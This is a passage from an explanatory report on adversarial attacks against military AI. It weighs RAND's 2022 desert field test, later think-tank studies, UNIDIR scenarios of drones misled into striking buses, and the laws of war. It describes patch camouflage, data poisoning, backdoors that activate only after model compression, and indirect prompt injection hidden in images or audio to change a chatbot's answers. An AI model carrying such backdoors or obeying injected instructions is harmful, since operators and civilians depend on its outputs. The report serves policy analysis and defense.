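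That comparison is unfair to the computed attack because its designers built it to fool transcription programs, and the team tested it on a program that identifies speakers. They explained that they lacked ready-made transcription models to test, and that the attack's perfect score on transcription was already established. The result shows that Red has easy methods for confusing speaker identification, but it doesn't show that an attack designed for that task would work less well than those methods.

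The team itself described such an attack, FAKEBOB, which other researchers published in 2021. It targets speaker recognition and needs only the ability to query a model. It succeeded 34 to 68 percent of the time against models it hadn't been computed for, and 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. The team noted that FAKEBOB's creators had worked in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, static from the link made the transcription program fail on both altered and unaltered speech.

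Blue has better defenses against the crude tricks. It can train its software on many sampling rates, and a statistical comparison separated recordings with static, low volume or low sampling rates from normal ones. The Carlini-Wagner recordings were much harder to pick out. In their most worried judgment, which is not among the headline findings, Zhang and colleagues warned that attacks on speech software "could be approaching operational relevance" and might become devastating as they came to require less knowledge.

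### Combining the sensors

The report's last line of defense is sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues drew their lessons about it from a fatal accident and did not test it against an attack.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Zhang and colleagues point out that it changed its label for her at least six times and discarded her previous positions each time. It therefore never had enough history to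 work out that she was walking into the car's path.

The team concluded from this that several sensors can fail at once, so a simple majority vote may give the wrong answer. It also concluded that a better system would keep a running model of every object it had seen and match each new detection to that model, even if the label had changed.

The crash supports the second lesson much better than the first. By the team's own reading, Uber's software relied on whichever sensor was reporting at the time instead of combining its sensors, so the crash did not test voting. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, either. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticized Uber's safety culture. Zhang and colleagues write that the investigators said Uber's revised software would have prevented the collision,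 but Fortune (2019) reported that the investigators were passing on Uber's own claim. Uber told them that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

A simple calculation shows the problem with voting more clearly. If each of Blue's three sensors independently misses the target 30 percent of the time, Blue misses it about 22 percent of the time when two sensors must agree and about 3 percent when one report is enough. If a patch then blinds the camera in 99 percent of cases, the majority rule misses the target about half the time and the one-report rule about 9 percent. If Red also stops using the radio, the majority rule almost never finds the target, however good the radar is.

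Accepting any single report also increases false alarms. If each sensor raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the one-report rule produces false alarms in about 14 percent of cases and the majority rule in less than 1 percent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that fusion can protect Blue or help Red, depending on the rule.

### Lessons from wartime radio and radar

Zhang and colleagues did not expect any defense to hold forever, and they looked to the Second World War for a way to manage this. The Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat each other's. Success depended on how quickly each side noticed that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and sent out a replacement.

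The team divided Blue's response to an attack on AI into similar steps and estimated how long they would take. Engineers would need days or weeks to develop a fix. Distributing new software would take hours, and training people to work differently would take weeks. The team could not estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, and statistical warnings.

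The missing estimate is the most important one. Operators can often tell when a radar is being jammed, but a detector that misses a truck gives them no sign of the error. The team wrote that Red can use an attack only once if Blue discovers it, but acknowledged that attacks designed to hide things are hard to discover. Red can keep using the same patch until Blue discovers it.

To close this gap, they mainly recommended that people watch both the enemy and the AI, looking for patterns in the AI's failures. They argued that Red would be unlikely to keep repainting a patch as large as a football field if Blue could find it within a few days. They also advised the Pentagon to follow published research on attacks, reproduce the attacks to see which would matter in the field, and fund research on defenses. They put model weights and training data first on their list of things to keep secret. They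 added that Blue should weigh the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks, which is consistent with how little Red gained from inside knowledge in the CIFAR-10 test.

### How far the verdict reaches

Zhang and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the description at the end of the report, they call these attacks "operationally infeasible to design and deploy". In their recommendations, they write that many attacks designed to hide objects currently have little real-world relevance. Elsewhere they write that the attacks they studied pose no significant operational risk today, but that this could change. The evidence, which comes from a few models, one vehicle, one desert and simulated radar reflectors, best supports the last statement. The team also say that their success rates illustrate the problem but do not settle it.

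Some of the limits come from what the RAND team chose to study. They left out decoys, although their patches were better at creating false objects than at hiding real ones. The printed sheets created false objects in the close-up photographs, and a few dozen of them might waste much of an analyst's day if the drone flew low enough. The team replied that decoys would at least give Blue examples to train against immediately, which a vehicle it never notices would not.

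The tests also left out digitally delivered attacks and data poisoning. If the National Academies committee was right to put cyber defense first, these attacks may matter more than the ones RAND tested. Results for painted and printed patterns don't show whether a contractor's training data is safe from poisoning.

The team's best answer to their critics is that many of their tests favored the attacker by giving him the exact model or letting him alter the data directly. A real enemy would have neither advantage, so an attack that fails in these tests should also fail in war. For the printed patches, this argument holds up well on the attacker's knowledge but less well on his skill and effort. A government that wanted to hide a missile launcher would compute its patches specifically for hiding, over thousands of simulated views, and would test them with its own drones for months. Hartnett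 and colleagues had limited computing power and trained each detector in eight hours or less. They suspected that even vastly greater resources would not produce a patch that worked in a wide range of conditions, but they called this a conjecture.

The detectors Red attacked were also weak. None was among the best available, and two were trained without desert images. The team argued that real users will often have to rely on public models and modest amounts of extra data. That may be true, but using weak detectors makes the result harder to interpret. A better detector might resist patches more strongly, or it might behave more consistently and so be easier to attack.

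Zhang and colleagues also reported, in a note, that they could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples. Selective reporting is common in many fields and would be a good reason to distrust the academic literature, but a failed reproduction can also mean that the second team did something differently. Because Zhang and colleagues don't identify the attacks in the note, other researchers can't check which explanation is right.

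## How later think-tank reports weighed RAND's finding

In December 2022, RAND published a study that doubted the threat from attacks meant to hide objects from AI. Over the next few years, a British officer repeated the study's figures, two government scientists cited it to support a different concern, and a former Pentagon official warned of attacks without discussing it. RAND's later work examined decoys, which the 2022 study had left out.

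### The squadron on the airfield

Patrick Hinton's *Adversarial AI* (2023), published by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center for AI, presents the warnings and the doubts together. It begins with an imagined case in which software searching aerial pictures for an intelligence analyst misses a squadron of enemy fighters parked on a rural airfield, because someone has attached colored patches to the jets.

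Hinton, who serves in the British Army's Royal Artillery, then explains why this would be "very difficult." Most researchers had pasted patches onto still images and never put them on real aircraft. A patch on a jet would have to keep working as the sensor flew over and its viewing angle changed. The attacker also doesn't know how large the jet will appear in the image, so he may make the pattern too small to work or large enough for someone to notice. Designing a new pattern for every target would be worthwhile only if the targets were very valuable.

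Hinton's firmest evidence is that software could still identify a patched vehicle every 3.3 seconds, and that a truly deceptive patch would have to be the size of a football field. His text doesn't name RAND, but both figures match those of Zhang and colleagues. He describes the first as the result of an experiment with patterns woven into camouflage paint, but it was a calculation that relied on the doubtful assumption that errors in neighboring frames are independent. Hinton therefore made the doubts about the threat sound firmer than they were, whereas Comiter had overstated the danger when he retold the stop-sign experiment.

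Hinton thought that patches suited parked targets better than moving ones, partly because of their size. But a parked jet has a weakness that a moving truck doesn't, since one correct detection gives away its position until it takes off. If a patch fools the software in 99 percent of independent looks, the chance that at least one look in 100 finds the jet is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Looks on different days, in different weather, are probably closer to independent than neighboring frames of a video are.

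Hinton saw a danger to his own side but thought governments still had time to address it. He wanted them to require robustness standards, developed with industry and academia, because developers were busy getting their systems to work at all. He also wanted militaries to make attacks harder by keeping models secret. An enemy without the model has to build his own version, and his attempts to learn more may give him away. Secrecy is a sensible precaution, but it made little difference in RAND's small test, so it may hinder attackers less than Hinton hoped.

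Two months later RSIS (2023), a think tank in Singapore, published a much more alarmed view. It described an "existential threat to AI itself" and argued that the dangers of highly advanced AI will arise only if the systems can't withstand people who try to manipulate or misuse them. This argument leaves out the harm such a system could do through its own errors, without an attack.

### Attack as one kind of error

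In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carol Kuntz, who worked at the Pentagon for more than 30 years, gives deliberate attacks a smaller place in a longer list of problems. The report also covers battlefields that no longer resemble the training data, chatbots that invent answers, and operators who trust a machine too readily. Kuntz expects an enemy to attack "ceaselessly" while changing methods. She calls these attacks "poisoned data", a term she applies to the inputs of a finished model as well as to its training data, so it includes evasion.

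One of Kuntz's two examples is a photograph of an academic building that software mistook for a dinosaur after a change nobody could see. The photograph is apparently Lohn's picture of Healy Hall, which he fed directly into the model. Kuntz's main text doesn't mention RAND's finding, so she never explains how an enemy would get such a change in front of a sensor.

The other example is better. An enemy programs a missile to feint to the right in every test flight, and American engineers record the flights and train their defenses to expect it. Just before an invasion, the enemy reprograms the missile to feint left. This requires only a good guess that the American model learned from those tests, not a break-in or a copy of the model. The trick would also fool a human gunner who had studied the same flights. Engineers could retrain the software once they had seen the new maneuver, but the enemy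 may need only the first salvo.

Kuntz also wants the United States to work toward a use of AI in which mistakes would be more serious than in RAND's scenario. Her "sensor and firing network" would cover a whole theater of war, identify hundreds or perhaps thousands of targets, assign a weapon to each and, under some conditions, fire without a person approving each shot. RAND had assumed that analysts would check what the software reported, but they would have little time to do so in a network this fast. An enemy who could make the network fire at nothing would have less need to hide. Each false target could also use up a real missile, and Kuntz notes that in one exchange Israel's Iron Dome missile defense system cost ten times as much to operate as Hezbollah's attack did.

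She asked the secretary of defense to give money and special authority for two to four years to several combatant commanders, the four-star officers who plan and run America's wars. They would develop new ways to use AI, tools for predicting its accuracy, and defenses against attacks on it. The secretary would have to approve sensitive algorithms before each operation. She also suggested giving front-line units the means to build a new database and retrain a model during a battle. This would help against the missile that feints left, but the enemy would control much of what the unit recorded and could poison the model that way, as the National Academies committee had described.

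RAND's European branch considered AI on a larger scale. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) thought Britain needed a clear and nuanced understanding of defense AI if it hoped to lead in the field. The main strategic risks they list include stronger non-state groups, escalation between great powers, less stable nuclear deterrence and the possible arrival of AI with general human abilities. RAND's desert findings give no reason to worry less about any of these risks. Black's later chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), also deliberately looks beyond tactical uses.

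### Break-ins before mathematics

Michael Smith and Joe Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy, cite RAND's finding in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* to support the view that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. They also claim that ordinary break-ins are often more practical for an attacker who already has access. They took this claim from a 2023 paper whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients" and didn't test it themselves. Attackers calculate gradients to find which way to change each pixel.

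These reports cite real incidents. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular library for building models. The standard installer downloaded that package instead of the real one, and it collected usernames and files from people's computers. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Just loading one could run an attacker's code. These incidents show that AI files can carry malware into an organization, but none involved a weapon or anyone making a model misidentify something.

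Smith and Ingram also describe a weakness that matters for drones. A small onboard computer may be unable to run a full-size model, so engineers compress the model, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that becomes active only after compression. An air force would miss this backdoor if it tested the full-size model but flew the compressed one. Testing the compressed model would at least give testers a chance to find it.

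The two scientists focused on protecting one's own systems. They recommend that anyone who builds or buys AI use digital signatures on models, test in isolated environments, limit automation, and have red teams examine the hardware and data as well as the model.

Their condition about access is a big assumption. *AutoDetect* (2025), a technical study of poisoned military detectors, makes the opposite assumption, that an enemy is unlikely to inject noise into images at the time of use because strict cybersecurity protects military systems. The researchers at first thought poisoning a detector looked feasible, and they had to collect and label their own pictures of military vehicles because so few were available. Each assumption may be right for different networks. An enemy facing a well-defended network can only paint objects or corrupt data from outside, while one facing a badly defended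 network has simpler options than adjusting pixels.

Data poisoning by outsiders is harder to dismiss. INSS, an Israeli think tank, warned in July 2026 that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to take it in. It judged the available defenses weak and recommended using several at once and keeping records of where data came from.

### Decoys by the hundred

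RAND returned to the subject of hiding in January 2026 with a report by a different team. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) look at quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They call their assessment preliminary, and it relies on mathematical models and history, whereas the 2022 study relied on tests.

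They expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deception. It would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. The enemy might see every tank without knowing which were real.

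Part of their argument is mathematical. To combine reports from several sensors, software has to decide which reports refer to the same object. Suppose three sensors each report ten objects. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match the second sensor's reports to the first's, and as many again for the third's, so the number of possible combinations is

(10!)² ≈ 13 trillion

Adding ten decoys that all three sensors can detect raises the number to (20!)², or about 6 followed by 36 zeros. RAND's team notes that this kind of problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, however powerful the computer.

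That is true, but a commander can't use it to predict how often decoys will work. Real tracking software doesn't try every combination, because most of them would put one truck in two places at once. It looks for a good answer, not a perfect one. If it correctly picks out eight launchers in ten, the hiding side may still lose the war.

The advice is compatible with RAND's 2022 report, which recommended sensor fusion as a defense, though the two seem to conflict. A printed pattern fools a camera but not radar, whereas a good decoy can fool several sensors with the right shape, a heater and a metal reflector. Zhang and colleagues had said that traditional tricks were often cheaper and more effective than computed ones. Their finding is a reason to worry less about patches, but a much weaker reason to trust software that searches for targets, since an enemy who gives up on patches can still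 buy decoys.

ScienceBlog describes an air battle between 300 excellent jets, able to destroy nine opponents for every jet lost, and 950 cheap drones. The report's section on quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. Cheap aircraft in such numbers could also serve as decoys. But the formula doesn't account for the risk that, if all 950 drones run the same recognition software, a trick that fools one may fool the rest.

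Heitzenrater and colleagues mainly see an opportunity for the United States. They advise its military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Under mission command, senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. AI could also help those defending U.S. networks by writing code with fewer flaws, but they warn that an enemy who took over an AI security monitor would gain control of whatever it protected.

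### Fooling the other side

Other military writers had already treated AI's weakness as something to exploit. In 2021 the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* described AI's main use in war for the near future as "find and fool". The software is very good at picking objects out of clutter but is also easy to deceive. In May 2022 a U.S. Naval Institute article proposed reviving dazzle camouflage for use against recognition software. This bold paint once made it hard for submarine captains to judge a ship's heading.

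The obstacles RAND identified apply to these plans as well. An American crew painting a ship wouldn't have the Chinese model and couldn't see whether the pattern had worked. The idea is easier to defend as a cheap gamble, because a navy has to paint its ships anyway and a pattern that fails against the software does little harm as long as it doesn't make the ship more conspicuous.

Zhang and colleagues wanted planners to ask whether an enemy wants to interfere with AI at all, and Chinese military writing indicates that China does. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the People's Liberation Army is training troops in "counter-AI warfare". Soldiers learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's systems. They also practice noticing when their own AI is wrong. A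 2024 study by Chinese military researchers, described by Defense One, lists backdoors and adversarial attacks among the available methods.

This is good evidence of motive, but not evidence that the methods work. Several of the methods in the Chinese plans don't involve computed patterns, including altering a vehicle's engine vibration, flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, and bombing data centers. An army with such plans would probably use computed patches only where they helped, and otherwise rely on simpler methods such as covering equipment with a tarpaulin.

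The Lieber Institute at West Point published the most aggressive American proposal, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). It argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' AI, under the law that governs covert action, and calls the strategy operationally viable. But an American spy would face the same obstacles as the enemy in the poisoned-drone example, and Lohn had advised restraint in 2020.

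### Familiar names

Lohn has contributed to several sides of this debate. He wrote CSET's primer on hacking AI, co-wrote RAND's 2022 report with six others, and gave UNIDIR an interview for its study of AI and international security. His views needn't conflict, since in the primer he attacks a model he had in hand, while the RAND report considers how an enemy would manage without one. But where CSET, RAND and UNIDIR agree, all three may be relying on Lohn.

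The reports overlap in evidence even more than in authorship. Hinton's main figures come from RAND, and Smith and Ingram cite RAND for the gap between laboratory and battlefield. Kuntz's dinosaur example seems to come from Lohn's one afternoon of programming. None of them adds a new trial against a vehicle in the open, so their agreement makes RAND's finding better known but adds little evidence that it is true.

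Neither RAND's 2024 study nor its 2026 study shares an author with the 2022 one, so the later reports are independent in that respect. The 2026 team did bring an older idea with them, the "fog of war machines." The phrase appeared in 2019 in War on the Rocks, a website for defense commentary, and Edward Geist, one of the 2026 study's seven authors, had developed the idea in an earlier book.

### What skill costs now

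RAND gave "high knowledge requirements" as a main reason for its finding. The phrase covers both knowing how to build an attack and knowing the target. AI agents now do much skilled programming, and they affect these two requirements differently.

None of these reports examines how the time and money needed for the attacks in the 2022 tests have changed. Hinton wrote before AI agents were common, and he counted the time and money needed to build a substitute model as a protection. Smith and Ingram discuss agents as targets, not as tools for attackers. Kuntz stresses how fast AI is advancing, but applies this to its uses and errors. RAND's 2026 report comes closest, since ScienceBlog describes its subject as war after AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. In that account, AI is used to plan deception and write safer software.

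Some evidence comes from ordinary hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had become better at discovering software flaws, and that developers increasingly report attackers, some linked to governments, using their models. It adds that incident reports rarely make it possible to say with confidence how much of a trend is due to AI. Better hacking would matter here mainly because it could help an enemy obtain the model, removing the obstacle that RAND considered so important.

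Basic attacks never took much work, as Lohn's 20 lines of code showed. The hard part was making a pattern work outdoors, which meant simulating thousands of views, training several substitute detectors and repeating the whole process after each failure. RAND's team skipped most of this for their printed patches. An AI agent can now do much of that programming, so the part of RAND's result that came from limited effort is now the least reliable. But easier programming doesn't increase the number of pixels a distant truck fills in an image, reveal what an enemy's classified footage looks like, or let a crew check from the ground whether a drone has detected them. An attacker also has to pay for test flights.

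Defenders also save money, but perhaps less time than they would like. Suppose an army takes 30 days to notice that a patch is fooling its software, 10 days to develop a fix and 1 day to distribute it, or 41 days in total. If agents cut development to 1 day, the total is still 32. Agents could also help the army notice the patch sooner by checking old footage for vehicles the software missed, provided another sensor or a later sighting shows where the vehicles were.

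Zhang and colleagues asked the Pentagon to estimate what resources an adversary would need for an attack. An estimate from 2021, when they finished their research, would now be badly out of date. The Pentagon could get a better one by repeating the desert test with patterns computed specifically for hiding. It could give one team AI agents and another only the tools of 2021, then compare how long each took to hide a Jeep from detection.

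## UNIDIR on accidents, law and escalation

RAND's researchers asked whether an attack on military AI would work. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has paid more attention to whether a successful attack would kill civilians, who would be responsible and whether the fighting would spread. Judged by these consequences, even an attack that seldom succeeds can matter.

UNIDIR first addressed the subject in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos 2019), a primer for policymakers on how military software collects and uses data and on threats to that data in hostile environments. In May 2021 the institute published a fuller study of how bad data makes autonomous systems fail.

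### Failures nobody can list in advance

An autonomous system acts on data it collects while operating. It will perform as it did in testing only if that data is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that war often makes this impossible, because battlefields are harsh, change quickly and contain people who want the system to fail. Some failures are therefore inevitable, but nobody can predict what they will be.

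Suppose a drone has one chance in 1,000 of an unforeseen failure on each flight. Over 2,000 flights, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

An air force could be fairly sure of an accident without knowing when it would happen, or whether a drone would mistake a tree for a soldier or a bus for a tank.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development data and the data encountered in use. The list describes what is wrong with the data, regardless of who caused it. Enemy deception fits most naturally under false data, but an enemy could cause any of the four problems. Smoke makes data incomplete, jamming lowers its quality, and a new kind of camouflage makes the battlefield look unlike the training images.

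The study distinguishes deception from ordinary error by cause but treats the results as much the same. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example of each. A robot's camera, trained in desert glare, misreads the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning. An enemy feeds false information to a scout robot that takes its location from a cell phone tower, and the robot marks the wrong street as safe. Holland Michel told the magazine about a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area "as a result of spoofing or bad data". Soldiers relying on the report wouldn't know it was wrong and might have no time to check.

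Combining the two causes makes sense if the concern is what happens to the civilians, but it is less helpful for estimating how often failures will happen. An enemy, unlike fog, can search for a drone's weak points, try many tricks and save the best one for when it will do the most damage. Peacetime flights can show roughly how often fog causes errors, but they show little about deception unless someone is trying to deceive the drone.

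There is also better evidence for ordinary error than for deliberate tricks. According to Popular Science, a military sensor company demonstrated its targeting software in a video in October 2020. A company executive praised the software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. The magazine's examples of deliberate tricks are civilian. In one, researchers put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign and caused a Tesla to accelerate to 85.

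### Two ways to fool an armed drone

Puscas separates attacks from accidents more clearly in her 2023 report for the institute. She sorts the technology's dangers into unintended safety failures, deliberate attacks, and mistakes people make when working with AI. She then considers how all three could affect relations between states.

In both of Puscas's attack scenarios, an armed drone hunting a convoy mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles. In the first, an intruder has changed the software's labels. The drone alerts its operators, who are far away and under pressure to act quickly. They approve the strikes because the software reports high confidence, and the drone hits the buses. She expects this to cause a "rapid and dangerous escalation", with military action going well beyond the original targets.

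In the second case, a saboteur has repainted the buses and the convoy, but the operators notice and switch off the recognition software. Nobody dies, but the operators trust the software less and need more time to find the real target. Puscas adds that in both cases the saboteur may belong to neither side, which could increase mistrust in unpredictable ways and make it harder to end the fighting.

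The description of the first attack is confused. In the scenario, someone alters categories in a dataset, but a note calls this a white-box attack that alters the system's inputs. These are different attacks, since changed training labels, unlike changed inputs, affect a drone only after engineers train a model on them.

It is easier to believe that operators would approve a bad strike. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Puscas reports that the crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, with confusing displays and too little training. Operational training had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody had fixed the problem or trained the crews to expect it. The operators had trusted the system "without question", and later investigations did not find them negligent.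 The incidents show that human approval may be a weak safeguard when a person has seconds to decide, but they don't show how likely an attack is, because no enemy had deceived the Patriot.

The escalation is more speculative. The drone in these scenarios is already fighting, so the danger is a wider or more brutal war. Another of Puscas's scenarios shows more clearly how a war might begin, and it involves no attacker. A surveillance drone is watching a contested border at a tense time when its vision-based navigation fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and it strays into the neighboring country's airspace. The neighbor may see this as a provocation and fire immediately. A third country that wanted the two to fight could try to cause the same error on purpose, and the neighbor would have little chance of telling the difference before it had to respond.

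### Permanent weaknesses and laborious attacks

Puscas concludes that AI systems have persistent "and in some cases, insurmountable" vulnerabilities, mainly because solving one problem can create another. Engineers can retrain a model to resist a known attack, but it may then handle other attacks less well or become too inaccurate at its normal work. She quotes two researchers who compared this to a game of whack-a-mole.

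She also covers attacks that slow a system down, which Lohn had left out of his primer for CSET. In a "sponge attack", an attacker gives a neural network an input that makes it use far more energy and computing time than usual. A drone that has to recognize its surroundings within a fraction of a second may fail because the right answer arrives too late.

Language models can also be attacked through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a picture or audio clip. When someone asks a chatbot about the file, the hidden instructions change the answer. Puscas connects this to the growing use of language models in intelligence work. An enemy who wanted to mislead analysts this way would have to get his file into the material they examine, as spies have long done with forged documents, but he wouldn't have to make a printed pattern that works when seen from the air.

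She concedes that many attacks are difficult, laborious and very time-consuming. Poisoning a model may require large amounts of data, and guessing how it works may take many attempts. She also notes, citing CSET's research, that in many contexts adversarial examples are not the most plausible form of attack.

These views are compatible, because even if some pattern can always fool a model, an enemy may be unable to find that pattern or get it in front of the camera. But Puscas deliberately doesn't rank the dangers, because she wrote the report to give governments a common list to start negotiations from. A diplomat therefore can't tell from it whether to worry more about painted buses or about a drone that gets lost.

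The report's table of defenses is not much help with the drone scenarios either. Its three techniques are mainly ways for several parties to train models or share data without exposing private information. None would help an operator whose software has mistaken a painted bus for a troop carrier. Retraining, which she discusses separately, is more relevant, as are methods that find a patch and black it out. Liu and colleagues had shown that such methods could restore most of a detector's accuracy in digital tests.

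### The Dutch aircraft study

Puscas relies on one experiment for evidence that patches could hide military equipment. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to hide aircraft, which are hard to cover quickly with a net. Most of the team worked for TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, and two were from the Dutch defense ministry. They reasoned that if software decides which images an analyst sees, the camouflage needs to fool only the software.

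The team used a public collection of about 2,800 images from Google Earth and satellites. They cut the images into squares 1,024 pixels wide, then used 2,200 squares containing planes to compute the patterns and another 850 to test them. They targeted YOLOv2, a public detector already trained on the same collection, and had full access to it.

A program pasted a random pattern onto every plane, turned it to a random angle, and added noise and changes in contrast to imitate real conditions. It then adjusted the pattern to make this total as small as possible:

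total = a × unprintable colors + b × roughness + detector's highest confidence

The first term favors colors that a printer can reproduce, and the second stops the pattern from turning into fine noise. The third hides the planes by lowering the detector's confidence below the level at which it reports an object. The constants a and b weight the first two terms. Each pattern took about 30 hours to compute on a single graphics card.

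Any patch placed on a plane hides part of it, so the team also tested patches of random noise. They treated the detector's output on the unaltered images as the correct answers, which gives those images an average precision of 100.

| Patch | Size compared with the box around the plane | Score with random noise | Score with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 20% of its width and height | 52.3 | 5.6 |
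| Small, on the plane | 10% of its width and height | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the plane | 20% of its width and height | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch, which covered only 1 percent of the box around the plane, is the best evidence that the pattern matters, because random noise of that size did almost nothing. A less colorful version was much weaker, and two smaller patches worked no better than one. The large patch's result is less impressive than it looks, because a sheet of random noise, which requires no computing, cut the score nearly in half.

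On a jet that fits in a box 15 meters wide, these patches would be 3 and 1.5 meters wide. RAND's team thought an enemy would need patches the size of football fields. The estimates differ partly because only the Dutch team computed its patterns specifically for hiding. But the Dutch team also used software to place the patterns directly into finished images. If each pixel covered 30 centimeters of ground, as in RAND's satellite pictures, the smaller patch would be five pixels wide. Haze or a slightly unsteady camera could blur a pattern that small into a single color.

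Adhikari and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested a printed patch on a real plane. They expected one to work because they had imitated real conditions and because other researchers had used printed patterns to hide people from detectors. The comparison with people is weak because they were generally much closer to the camera than a plane is to a surveillance drone. Puscas also mentions the missing test, but she repeats the team's optimism and writes that such research has revealed "the effectiveness of relatively simple ways to carry out attacks". The experiment supports that claim only when the images are edited and the attacker has the detector.

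By 2023 she could have used better evidence. RAND had published its field test in December 2022, and the printed patches failed to hide a Jeep. Her bibliography doesn't list the test, although it lists a 2020 RAND study of the ethics of military AI, and she interviewed Lohn, a co-author of the field test report, in February 2023. She also left out research that would have helped her case. Du and colleagues had reduced a detector's confidence from the air by putting printed patches on the roofs of real cars, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes their work immediately after the Dutch study. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports patterns that worked when placed beside the target, where the Dutch patches had been weak, and describes physical tests of some of them at reduced scale.

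To test whether the patches themselves could be detected, Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector to find ten existing patches, including some from the Dutch team. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no missed patches and no false alarms. If an air force ran such a detector alongside its normal software, which it could do, a patch would help the air force find the plane.

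That score came from patches the program had seen in training. In the next experiment, also entirely digital, Van Etten computed 24 new patches for vehicles in drone images and trained another program on ten of them. The patches lowered the average score for finding vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, but the new program scored 0.68 at finding the patches. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, probably because it had trained mostly on colored ones. An enemy with a new kind of pattern might therefore have an advantage until the defender collected some examples.

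### Why a rare attack can matter in law

The legal argument concerns what people must do about errors they know are possible, so it doesn't depend on the Dutch study. Under the laws of war, armed forces must distinguish civilians from military targets and do what is feasible to verify what they are attacking. They may also use ruses such as camouflage and decoys to deceive each other, as long as these break no other rule.

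Puscas writes in a note that altering the software's labels so that it targets civilian buses would violate the principle of distinction. Painting military insignia on the buses seems open to the same objection, since it also draws fire toward civilians. Painting the convoy to hide it is much closer to ordinary camouflage, so the same method could be lawful or unlawful depending on how it is used.

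When a pattern misleads a weapon, it may be hard to decide who has carried out an attack. *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack*, an article on the laws of war, contrasts this with a hacker who seizes a weapon and fires it. The hacker controls the weapon, so the rules on attacks apply to him. A person whose sunglasses briefly confuse a weapon has not taken control of it in any ordinary sense, even if it then fires at someone else.

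According to Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, states broadly agree that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but until recently hardly anyone in the debate took deliberate attacks on a weapon's AI seriously. The operators in Puscas's first scenario have formal control, because the drone can't fire without their approval. They still approve a strike on buses because the intruder has manipulated what they see.

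Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically have anticipated, but everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and this may be reason enough to expect harm. The second point is stronger when deception causes the failure, because researchers have been publishing ways to fool image recognition since 2013. Even a commander who did not foresee the particular trick can't easily claim that such attacks were unimaginable. A court might reasonably ask whether a second sensor or another minute of checking would have revealed the buses, even if an attack was unlikely.

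There is a good argument for using AI even though enemies can deceive it. The law requires only feasible precautions, and people also bomb the wrong targets. Puscas cites a principle from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that the risks of AI should be balanced against the risks of not using it. Suppose that in 10,000 decisions, analysts working alone would wrongly approve 20 strikes on civilians, while analysts using software would approve 13, including 3 because an enemy had deceived the software. The software would still prevent seven wrongful strikes, so giving it up because of the enemy's deception would lead to more civilian deaths.

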